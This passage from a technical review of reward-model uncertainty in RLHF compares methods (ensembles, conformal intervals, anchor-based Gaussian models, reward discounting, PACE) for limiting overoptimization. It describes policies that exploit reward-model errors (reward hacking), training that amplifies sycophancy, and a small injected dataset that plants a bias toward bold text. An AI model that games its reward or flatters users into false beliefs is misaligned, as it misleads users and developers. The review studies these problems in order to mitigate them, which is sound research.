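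Few of the DPO comparisons control for divergence in this way, even though rDPO applies more optimization pressure than DPO, and cDPO applies less. Wu and colleagues report divergence for their own method, Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model finds improbable. With 40% of the labels flipped in Anthropic's data, DPO reached a KL divergence of 8.32 and a win rate of 49.0%, while Dr. DPO reached 7.96 and 61.7%, so the improvement didn't come from moving further from the reference model. But Dr. DPO won only 56.7% with no injected flips. Extra noise should not improve a model, so these win rates may be off by several points.

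### Longer training

Most of these studies report a single training length, so they provide little evidence on whether noisy rewards break down sooner under stronger pressure. Liang and colleagues, however, trained on summaries for up to three epochs and measured win rates against human-preferred summaries. With 20% flips, plain DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three for the Mistral model, and from 42.4% to 39.2% for a Llama model. Without injected flips, the Llama model improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs. The proposal predicts this pattern. ROPO's win rate with 20% flips rose over the three epochs, from 68.8% to 77.8% for Mistral, which suggests that a better loss can postpone or prevent the decline.

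Memorization could explain both results. It also fits a small experiment in which Nishimori and colleagues trained an image model for 100 epochs to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 90% to 58% under the ordinary loss and from 92% to 71% under a symmetric one. But Ray Chowdhury and colleagues saw no steady decline in their movie-review test. Plain DPO's reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 steps on. None of these experiments measured divergence as training went on, so they can't show how many nats of divergence the model had reached when performance peaked.

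### Errors that depend on the response

Studies that inject label flips usually give every pair the same probability of being flipped. Human errors depend on what the rater is reading, which Nishimori and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. In the mildest form of this dependence, raters make more mistakes on close pairs. Gao and colleagues simulated this in two ways and found about the same damage as from uniform flips at the same overall rate. Dropping the pairs that the gold reward model scored close together improved the results under this noise, even though it removed over half of the data, but it did not help with uniform flips.

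An annotator's habit is worse when it is tied to the content of responses. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, and argue that this one-sided noise is equivalent to uniform noise because a developer can randomly swap the order of the two responses. Swapping works if the annotator favors whichever response appears on the left, but not if they favor GPT-4, because they will mislabel every pair in which GPT-3 gave the better answer, regardless of order. The reward model then learns to prefer GPT-4's style.

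Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, but each rate must stay below one half. Once most raters get a pair wrong, correction makes the reward worse. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Training with the ordinary loss gives the false answer a reward 0.85 higher than the true one. A developer who assumes that 25% of labels are random flips will infer that 90% of error-free raters would prefer the false answer, and the correction widens the gap to 2.2.

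## The case for measuring uncertainty response by response

Raters make more mistakes on some responses than on others, so a single reliability figure may not show where a reward is weak. If rater noise on a dimension has an average variance of 0.25, the variance might be 0.25 for every response, or 0.1 for nine responses in ten and 1.6 for the tenth. The dimension's reliability is the same in both cases, but in the uneven case training can drift toward the responses with the least trustworthy scores. A single limit on optimization pressure for the whole dimension would then be too strict for most responses and too loose for the rest. The alternative is to reduce the pressure only for responses whose rewards are doubtful.

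Rater agreement also can't distinguish between reward models that learned from the same labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Optimizing against only some of them caused overoptimization. Validation loss didn't predict which ones either, since the reward model with the highest loss was among those that did not cause it.

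### Rater disagreement and model uncertainty

A response's score can be uncertain for two reasons. Raters may disagree about the response (aleatoric uncertainty), in which case more labels measure the disagreement more precisely but don't remove it. Or the reward model may have trained on too few similar responses to predict what raters would say (epistemic uncertainty), which more labels can fix.

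A developer can separate the two with an ensemble. Suppose each reward model in the ensemble predicts a probability p that raters prefer response A to response B, and let m be the average of these predictions. Then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. On the right, the average of p(1 − p) is the rater disagreement that the models predict, and the variance of p is model uncertainty. If five models all predict 50%, the total is 0.25, and all of it is rater disagreement. The ensemble has no spread, although raters are as divided as they can be. If the five models predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the total is again 0.25, but just over half of it (0.128) is model uncertainty. Raters might be nearly unanimous about that pair if someone asked them.

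An ensemble penalty can therefore allow more optimization where a reliability budget would allow less, and the reverse. A dimension with low agreement but plenty of data will have little ensemble spread, so the penalty hardly restrains it. A dimension with high agreement can have a large spread on the unusual responses that a policy produces during training. The best argument for measuring uncertainty response by response is that agreement statistics describe the responses raters saw, and a policy under strong optimization pressure produces others.

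### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Let r₁ to r_K be the scores that K reward models give a response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- mean: (r₁ + … + r_K) / K
- worst case: min(r₁, …, r_K)
- variance-penalized: mean − λ · variance

Averaging cancels independent errors, but one model that scores a response far too high can still pull the average up. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the response. But it also gives a good response a low score whenever any one model does. The variance penalty is a compromise between the two, and λ sets its strength.

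If three models score a response 4, 4 and 1, its mean is 3, its worst case is 1 and its variance is 2, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers its score to 2. A response that all three models score at 2.5 gets 2.5 under all three rules. Averaging therefore favors the disputed response, while the worst-case and variance-penalty rules favor the undisputed one.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of scores with a more pessimistic one, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old. The adversary minimizes the average score plus this cost. The solution weights each score in proportion to e^(−r/β), so low scores count for more, and the reward of the response becomes

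−β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

When β is very large, the penalty for shifting weight between scores is so strong that the expression reduces to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expression equals mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β).

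The table applies the expression to the scores 4, 4 and 1. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of the squared deviations by K, which gives a variance of 2 for these scores, while Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1, which gives 3.

| β | Exact expression | Normal formula, variance 2 | Normal formula, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −7.00 | −12.00 |

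At β = 0.1 the normal formula gives a reward far below 1, the lowest score any model gave, and no reweighting of the three scores could justify that. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem. They still recommend the normal formula as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. (With five models, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%.)

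For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, so the developer has nothing to tune. Earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues cast doubt on that choice. With a KL penalty of 0.01, they got good results at λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would set λ at 50 and give the disputed response a reward of −97. Hahami and colleagues also allow a separate β for the adversary, but the developer would then have to tune it. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of these settings.

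The same paper also derives an optimistic rule. If one treats the reward as unknown, with no adversary, Bayesian reasoning leads to β · log(average of e^(r/β)). At β = 1, this gives the disputed response 3.62, which is more than its mean. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't favor pessimism. The case for pessimism rests on the empirical observation that optimization tends to find the responses whose errors are positive.

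A variance penalty moves the policy away from responses whose scores are more uncertain than the rest, but it cannot restrain a dimension that is equally uncertain for every response. If every coherence score had a variance of 2, the penalty would subtract the same amount from all of them, and training would optimize coherence as hard as before. This limitation matters when choosing between this approach and a budget for each dimension.

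### Ensembles under label noise

Coste and colleagues were the first to test these rules on language models. Their gold model was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. They trained ensembles of five smaller proxy reward models, each with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels.

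One version of the data had 25% of its labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But flipping 25% of labels produces more disagreement than that. Two raters who each flip 25% of labels independently agree on only 62.5% of pairs, which is near the low end of the 60% to 75% agreement that the paper cites for real datasets.

They optimized with best-of-n selection, drawing up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats. They also trained for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

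In best-of-n selection with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter were flipped. The gold score never began to fall under the worst-case or variance-penalized rules, but it did under averaging when labels were noisy. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any overoptimization through best-of-n selection, which fits the proposal's assumption that noisier labels make the peak come earlier.

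PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing performance, and the result held when training continued to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, and its policy ended up with a much lower gold score.

The table shows how often the gold model scored each ensemble's final responses above those from single reward models when 25% of labels were flipped. The 1.3-billion-parameter PPO runs lasted 6,000 steps.

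| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, most of the benefit came from averaging, which needs no measure of uncertainty. The variance penalty mattered more in PPO, where it added seven or eight points, plausibly because PPO can move the policy to responses that the starting model would almost never produce, where the reward models differ most.

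Coste and colleagues repeated both tests with 35% of the labels flipped, using the 44-million-parameter reward models and a KL penalty of 0.01. Ensembles again raised the gold score and limited overoptimization. Two raters with that flip rate would agree on 54.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so the method seems to tolerate very noisy labels as long as the flips are random.

The experiments also show that ensemble spread reflects label noise as well as model uncertainty. The variance between the five reward models started much higher with 25% flipped labels than with clean ones. Random flips make a reward model harder to estimate from limited data, so different seeds lead to different fits. With enough data, this part of the spread would disappear. During PPO on the noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under averaging but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with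 λ = 0.1, so the penalty kept the policy among responses that the reward models scored consistently.

The sample answers are less encouraging. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained against a single reward model repeated several times that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A policy of that size may not know the distance, but the ensemble did not discourage it from making one up.

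### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models reveals an error only if some members don't make it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the reward models shared a pretrained language model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the other, they also came from separate pretraining runs. Both beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining generalized better. But even those did not eliminate reward hacking, because in several cases all the members had similar error patterns and the policy exploited them.

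The spread between reward models can greatly understate the error in their average. Suppose each of five models has an error with variance v, and any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The expected variance between the models is only 0.2v, while the error in their average has a variance of 0.84v. Adding more models would hardly help, since that variance can't fall below 0.8v.

Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which the members share one pretrained model and differ in their seeds. All five members also trained on the same flipped labels, so disagreement between them could not reveal anything they had all learned from those labels. The ensembles' good results may partly reflect an easy test, because random flips leave most labels correct. Human raters, however, can share a preference for long or confident answers, and every member of an ensemble trained on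 their labels would learn that preference.

### Choosing a measure of model uncertainty

Training several complete reward models is expensive, and researchers have proposed cheaper ways to estimate the same uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a February paper from ETH Zurich, compares four:

- an ensemble of small output networks that share one frozen language model
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout the model
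- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass and measures how much the score changes
- a Bayesian linear head, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer

The Bayesian head shows most clearly how model uncertainty differs from rater disagreement. Its uncertainty about a response is smaller when the training comparisons covered similar features. In the simplified version that the paper tests, the calculation uses only the features of the compared responses, not which one raters preferred, so reversing every label in the dataset would not change the uncertainty estimates.

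*RewardUQ* computes a confidence interval for each reward model's score of every response. It counts a prediction about which of two responses is better as confident if their intervals don't overlap, and a method scores well if its confident predictions are mostly right. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small output networks did better after training on UltraFeedback. The size and origin of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when it had already been trained as a reward model, a step that most earlier studies skipped. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, apparently because larger models were more often confident and wrong.

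Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so two models can make the same prediction for every comparison and still give the same response very different scores. This difference would show up as uncertainty in an ensemble. To address this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that pulls all scores toward zero, and notes that researchers often overlook this step.

The researchers deliberately left policy training out of the comparison, to judge the estimates separately from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. It remains unknown whether the methods that rank highest in their test would also postpone overoptimization the longest.

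### Prediction intervals inside GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) avoids ensembles by training one reward model to predict a range of ratings for each response. The model predicts this range as a series of quantiles: the value that 10% of ratings should fall below, the value for 20%, and so on. The median serves as the reward.

Pan and colleagues then adjust the ranges by conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to set the width of the intervals. For each held-out response, they count how many neighboring gaps between quantiles are needed to cover the actual rating, always choosing the narrowest block. They pick the count that covers 90% of the held-out ratings and use it for every new response. The intervals then contain the rating at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new responses come from the same distribution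 as the held-out ones. Training a policy breaks this condition, as they acknowledge.

The width of the interval mostly measures rater disagreement, although it is presented as the reward model's own uncertainty. The quantiles describe the spread of ratings among responses that the model treats as similar, and more data would not eliminate that spread.

During GRPO, they convert each width into a noise variance. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves the signal variance, and the advantage of response i becomes

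[signal / (signal + noiseᵢ)] · (rᵢ − group mean) / √signal

Their example is a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer earns a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords earns 20. With two other responses in the group, the mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one 1.66. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the bad answer and 1 for the others. The new formula reduces the bad answer's advantage to about 0.40. But it also makes the good answer's advantage worse, at −0.22, because it still subtracts the plain group mean, which the inflated reward has raised. (STAR-GRPO reweights the center of the group to avoid this.)

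When all responses in a group are equally noisy, the formula from Pan and colleagues gives the ordinary GRPO advantages multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of the group's variance that is signal. Pan and colleagues state that it reduces to ordinary GRPO in this case, but the extra factor shrinks every advantage when reliability is low. This makes the formula more useful than a variance penalty for restraining a whole dimension. However, the published conversion from width to noise overstates the noise variance fourfold, because it uses the full width of the interval where the formula for a normal distribution uses half.

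The evidence so far covers only prediction. Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variance in ratings the reward model explained. The figure was 54% on HelpSteer, compared with 40% for an ordinary ensemble and 36% for a random half. On UltraFeedback it was 79%, compared with 63% and 56%. The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training.

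### Caution in an earlier training stage

In another June paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that a more cautious start led to more damage from reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where higher values are more cautious. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models, and tracked its accuracy on grade-school math problems as the true reward. Cumulative damage, measured by how far the proxy reward ran ahead of accuracy, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

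The paper's explanation is that a high β narrows the range of responses, and that further training then exploits a region where the reward models differ. The average spread of the reward models rose slightly with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. The rest of the explanation is doubtful, because the variety of the policy's output, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three values of β, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that entropy should rise with β.

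The main result is also weak, because three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. β also set the KL penalty in the later stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier stage. The damage measure may have failed in the low-β run, where the gap between proxy reward and accuracy swung to about −3 million. The measure divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant, so a swing that large suggests a starting accuracy of zero. Any correct answer would then have registered as a huge gain and hidden the damage at that step. Because the reward was a plain average, the experiment doesn't test cautious ways of combining an ensemble. At most, the result gives developers a reason to check whether a tight limit in one stage of training causes problems in the next.

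### Learning how much raters disagree

Some methods bring rater disagreement back in, but for each response rather than for a whole dimension. A Gaussian reward model gives every response an average quality r and a standard deviation s, and assumes that each judgment draws a value from that distribution. Raters then prefer A to B with probability

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s would mark a response that people judge very differently.

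Pairwise labels alone can't determine s. If A is better than B by 1 point and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of raters prefer A. It predicts the same 76% if the gap and both standard deviations double. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) proves that multiplying every r and every s by the same number never changes any preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance, but it can then express a split vote only as a small difference in quality.

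To solve this, Fang and colleagues add two labels for individual responses, called anchors, which record whether the response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above the low bar and 50% place it above the high bar, the response must have r = 1 and s = 2. If 98% place it above the low bar instead, r is still 1 but s is only 1. They prove that the two percentages are enough to solve for r and s for every response.

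They tested the method on four datasets with several annotators per comparison. A 3-billion-parameter model with anchors, trained on one of these datasets (MultiPref), chose the better response in 78% to 82% of comparisons on a common benchmark. The Gaussian model without anchors scored 73%, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 72%. On a second benchmark, a version with anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

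In best-of-n selection, choosing responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution gave better results, according to a gold reward model, than choosing by the average. This is another way to penalize uncertainty, since the 10th percentile, for example, is r − 1.28s. In PPO, the policies trained with anchors kept improving or held steady. Fang and colleagues report rapid reward hacking for the Gaussian model without anchors and for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, but not for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. Vote shares produce smaller reward gaps where raters are split, so this small difference between the two Bradley–Terry models offers some support for applying less pressure there.

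However, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from human raters, and gave each response one yes-or-no answer per bar. The variance the model learns from such labels reflects how hard it is to predict the outside judge, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. The outside judges also supplied information the baselines never received, which could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

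### Discounting where annotators disagree

The most direct use of disagreement comes from Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, an April paper. It assumes that the expected gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most some function that increases with both model uncertainty and annotator disagreement. This is the reliability proposal's central assumption, applied to single actions. Singha offers no separate evidence for it, and uses it to justify dividing the estimated value of each action by

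1 + λ(a · σ_model + b · σ_human)

where σ_model is the spread of an ensemble's value estimates, σ_human is the spread of the annotators' rewards, and a and b set the balance between them. With λ = 2 and both weights at 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 4, a model spread of 1 and an annotator spread of 3 keeps a value of only 0.8.

Singha tested the method on simulated robots and small grids, not on language models. In the grids, an agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or linger on a trap that earned it 4 points but did harm. The table shows how many times per episode the agent entered the trap on the smallest grid.

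| Discount based on | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 16.2 |
| Annotator disagreement | 9 |
| Model uncertainty | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Measuring both uncertainties without discounting the value still left 13.5 trap visits. Annotator disagreement therefore helped, but less than model uncertainty did. The agent with both discounts had a true return of −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary training. Its return was still negative, so avoiding the trap did not mean it was doing the task. Results for the largest grid are hard to interpret because one table lists 10 trap visits for this method over the last 100 episodes and another lists 274.

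The formula would need changes before anyone used it on a language model. Dividing by a number greater than 1 lowers positive values but raises negative ones, so an action with an uncertain value of −4 could end up at −0.8 and rank above an action with a known value of −1. Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score should make no difference, but with this formula it would change which responses the discount favors.

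A more basic problem is that Singha simulated all three annotators. One gave stable, accurate rewards, one consistently rated the trap as somewhat attractive, and the third gave erratic rewards on the trap. Disagreement was high exactly where the reward was wrong because Singha designed the experiment that way. If all three annotators had rated the trap as equally attractive, σ_human would have been zero and their ratings would have given the agent no reason to avoid it.

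## The case that agreement is the wrong quantity to measure

Optimization moves a policy toward the responses with the highest proxy scores. Critics of agreement-based limits argue that what matters is how good those responses really are, which agreement between raters doesn't measure. Raters may agree about every response and still share a preference for long, neatly formatted or flattering answers. A limit based on agreement then wouldn't stop training from exploiting that preference.

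### Preferences that raters share

Suppose raters' helpfulness scores have three independent parts: true quality with a variance of 1, a taste for long answers that all raters share, also with a variance of 1, and individual noise with a variance of 0.25. The reliability of the scores is 2/2.25, or 0.89, because the shared taste counts as a real difference between responses. Their correlation with true quality is only 0.67. Suppose coherence scores also have a true-quality variance of 1, but no shared taste and a noise variance of 1. Their reliability is 0.50, yet they correlate 0.71 with true quality. A reliability budget would allow more optimization of helpfulness, although its scores are the worse proxy. Averaging over more raters would widen the gap between the two correlations, because it can raise the one for coherence to nearly 1 but the one for helpfulness to no more than 0.71.

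*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tastes in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. These figures can't show whether users preferred the format or the content, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

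A second test did separate them, but only for AI judges. The team took answers that contained bold text and removed only the bold. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time. In the same test with lists, it preferred the version with a list 76% of the time.

A reward model can learn this kind of preference from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison with bold text from a preference dataset, then added some in which a bold answer always beat the same answer without bold. When these additions made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. An addition that small can change percent agreement by at most about a point, so a developer monitoring agreement would hardly notice it.

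The team then optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model that favored bold text and lists. Ordinary DPO, which labels all its responses once at the start, increased the model's use of both. PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly labels new responses from the current policy increased it further, with the same number of queries to the reward model.

The remedy that worked was correcting the reward. The team trained a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbs the effect of formatting, and discarded that output after training. This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary preference tests. But a developer has to know which feature to look for before using this method.

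### When optimization amplifies flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which training increases it. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that endorse the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those responses and m₀ the average among responses that correct the user. If training reaches its exact solution, the share of endorsing responses changes by

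p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost always corrects the user, so the policy then changes little unless the reward strongly favors flattery.

When β is large, optimization is gentle and the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of the endorsements earn 0 and the remaining 1%, which are exceptionally charming, earn 5. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

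| β | Responses that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

A developer who tried only gentle training would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy, although stronger optimization would eventually increase it. (In Shapira and colleagues' version, the rare high rewards go to corrections, so stronger optimization eventually helps.) Rater agreement would not reveal this reversal, because raters would be almost unanimous about the responses that cause it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer a charming endorsement to a correction 98% of the time.

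The paper also shows that if the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' preferences and data are unlimited, the average reward of endorsements minus that of corrections equals the average log odds that raters prefer an endorsement to a correction. Log odds have no lower limit, so a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many slight preferences for endorsements. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer the endorsing answer with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 while the learned reward still penalizes endorsement on average.

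For instance, suppose 80% of endorsements beat a correction nine times in ten, and the other 20% win once in 10,000. Raters then prefer the endorsement in 72% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.08 lower than a correction's. Two independent raters would give the same label 86% of the time, but one can't tell from that figure which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

The example becomes far-fetched when the majority is large. If raters preferred endorsements 90% of the time, the average reward could still penalize them only if the unpopular endorsements lost at odds of more than a billion billion to one. No real dataset could teach a reward model a gap that large. The theorem is a good reason not to infer a reward's direction from a modest majority, but it has little bearing on cases where nearly all raters prefer to be agreed with.

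Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the rest. The two sets of responses were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

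A single budget for a whole dimension would limit the harm on prompts where the reward favors flattery, but it would also limit the improvement on prompts where the reward favors the truth. The paper instead proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward given to endorsing responses. For each prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in sycophancy is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is below m₀. The penalty requires a reliable detector of endorsement, and training may produce responses that evade the detector.

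### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

The closest direct test of agreement as a predictor comes from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Their method, PACE, forecasts how much human-rated quality will improve when a developer optimizes a proxy gently. At a KL divergence of d nats,

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

The coefficient A measures how closely the proxy follows human ratings overall. It equals √2 times their covariance, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. For a proxy with independent normal noise, A√d equals the earlier Gaussian formula, σ√ρ · √(2d), and B is zero.

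B measures how the curve bends. Let z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, and J the human rating minus its average. Then

B = average of Jz² − ⅔ · (average of Jz) · (average of z³)

The first term is positive if responses with extreme proxy scores, high or low, have above-average quality. The second term corrects for skew in the proxy scores. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off.

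A developer can estimate both numbers before any training, from a few hundred items that several people have rated. One rater's scores are the proxy, and the average of the other raters' scores is the human rating. If the proxy is an AI judge or a reward model, the human rating is the average of all the human raters' scores. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each dataset, then reweighted the other 70% toward high proxy scores and compared the actual gain in human ratings with the forecast.

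One rival forecast uses reliability alone. It keeps the form A√d but replaces A with √2 times the variance of the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. This forecast would be correct if the proxy were the human average plus independent noise. The table gives the average error at d = 0.10. SummEval contains machine-written summaries, WMT contains translations, and OpenMEVA contains short stories. Each dataset has its own rating scale, so only errors in the same column are comparable.

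| Forecast | SummEval, human proxy | WMT, human proxy | OpenMEVA, human proxy | SummEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A√d + Bd | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| A√d only | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Reliability alone | 0.088 | 0.623 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| No gain at all | 0.215 | 0.852 | 0.333 | 0.068 |

Reliability alone predicted the gain from human proxies less accurately than PACE did, but more accurately than assuming no gain. For the GPT-4o judge, it was less accurate than assuming no gain. When Choi and colleagues replaced the proxies with random or shuffled scores, the real gain fell to about zero, but the reliability formula still predicted a large gain because it does not account for whether the proxy and the human ratings move together.

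The results for human proxies are weaker evidence against measuring agreement than they appear. When the proxy is a single rater, its covariance with the average of the other raters is a measure of agreement. This covariance should equal the reliability of one rating times the variance of the ratings, so A should equal √2 times the reliability times the standard deviation. With the published reliabilities for SummEval's crowd workers, this formula gives 0.65 for coherence, 0.67 for consistency, 0.63 for fluency and 0.59 for relevance, which match the measured values of A to two decimal places. For the expert raters, the formula comes within 9% of the measured values.

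So reliability can predict A very well, and the rival forecast failed mainly because Choi and colleagues treated the average of the other raters as free of noise. With four other crowd workers and a reliability of 0.49, about 21% of the variance in that average is still noise, which makes the forecast of A about 26% too high. The error is smaller where raters agree more, which probably explains the near tie on OpenMEVA, whose average reliability is about 0.75. A developer who used measured reliability would get roughly the errors in the table's second row. The GPT-4o result is stronger evidence for the critics, because agreement among people doesn't show whether a judge agrees with them. The same problem arises with a reward model.

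Reliability also leaves out B. The next table shows SummEval's expert ratings, with the average gain at 0.10 nats in rating points and in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Dimension | Reliability | A | B | Gain (points) | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.90 | 1.22 | −0.81 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.84 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
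| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.71 | −0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gain levels off fastest on consistency and fluency, the two dimensions on which experts agree most, probably because both average about 4.7 out of 5 and most summaries have little room to improve. Coherence gains more points than consistency despite its much lower reliability, but when gains are measured in standard deviations, they nearly follow the order of reliability. Part of the proposal therefore holds after rescaling, as it did in the Gaussian example, but rescaling doesn't explain how quickly the gains level off.

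B is hard to estimate, though. It made up only 1% to 13% of the predicted gain, depending on the dataset and d, and between a quarter and a half of its confidence intervals included zero.

All these tests cover very gentle optimization. If proxy scores are normally distributed, 0.10 nats raises their average by 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-2 selection, the weakest kind, already uses about 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues warn against reading a negative B as a forecast of decline, and their main experiments don't reach the range where true reward might fall. The experiments also reweight fixed pools of existing texts, so they can't include the strange new responses that a policy may produce.

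In one small experiment, Choi and colleagues did train a model, using DPO on 3 billion parameters with one reward model as the proxy and another in place of human raters. At an average of 0.04 nats, the real gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have given. PACE's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.025 for predicting from reliability alone and 0.021 for assuming no gain. PACE was the most accurate of the three, but its error was almost as large as the gain, so its predictions here were of little practical use.

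PACE doesn't solve shared error either, because it measures quality by the average human rating. If every rater likes long summaries, PACE will forecast a gain from making summaries longer.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the response that people preferred. Accuracy is a more direct guide to the trained policy's quality than rater agreement is, because it compares the reward model itself with human labels. If even accuracy predicts that quality poorly, agreement is unlikely to do better.

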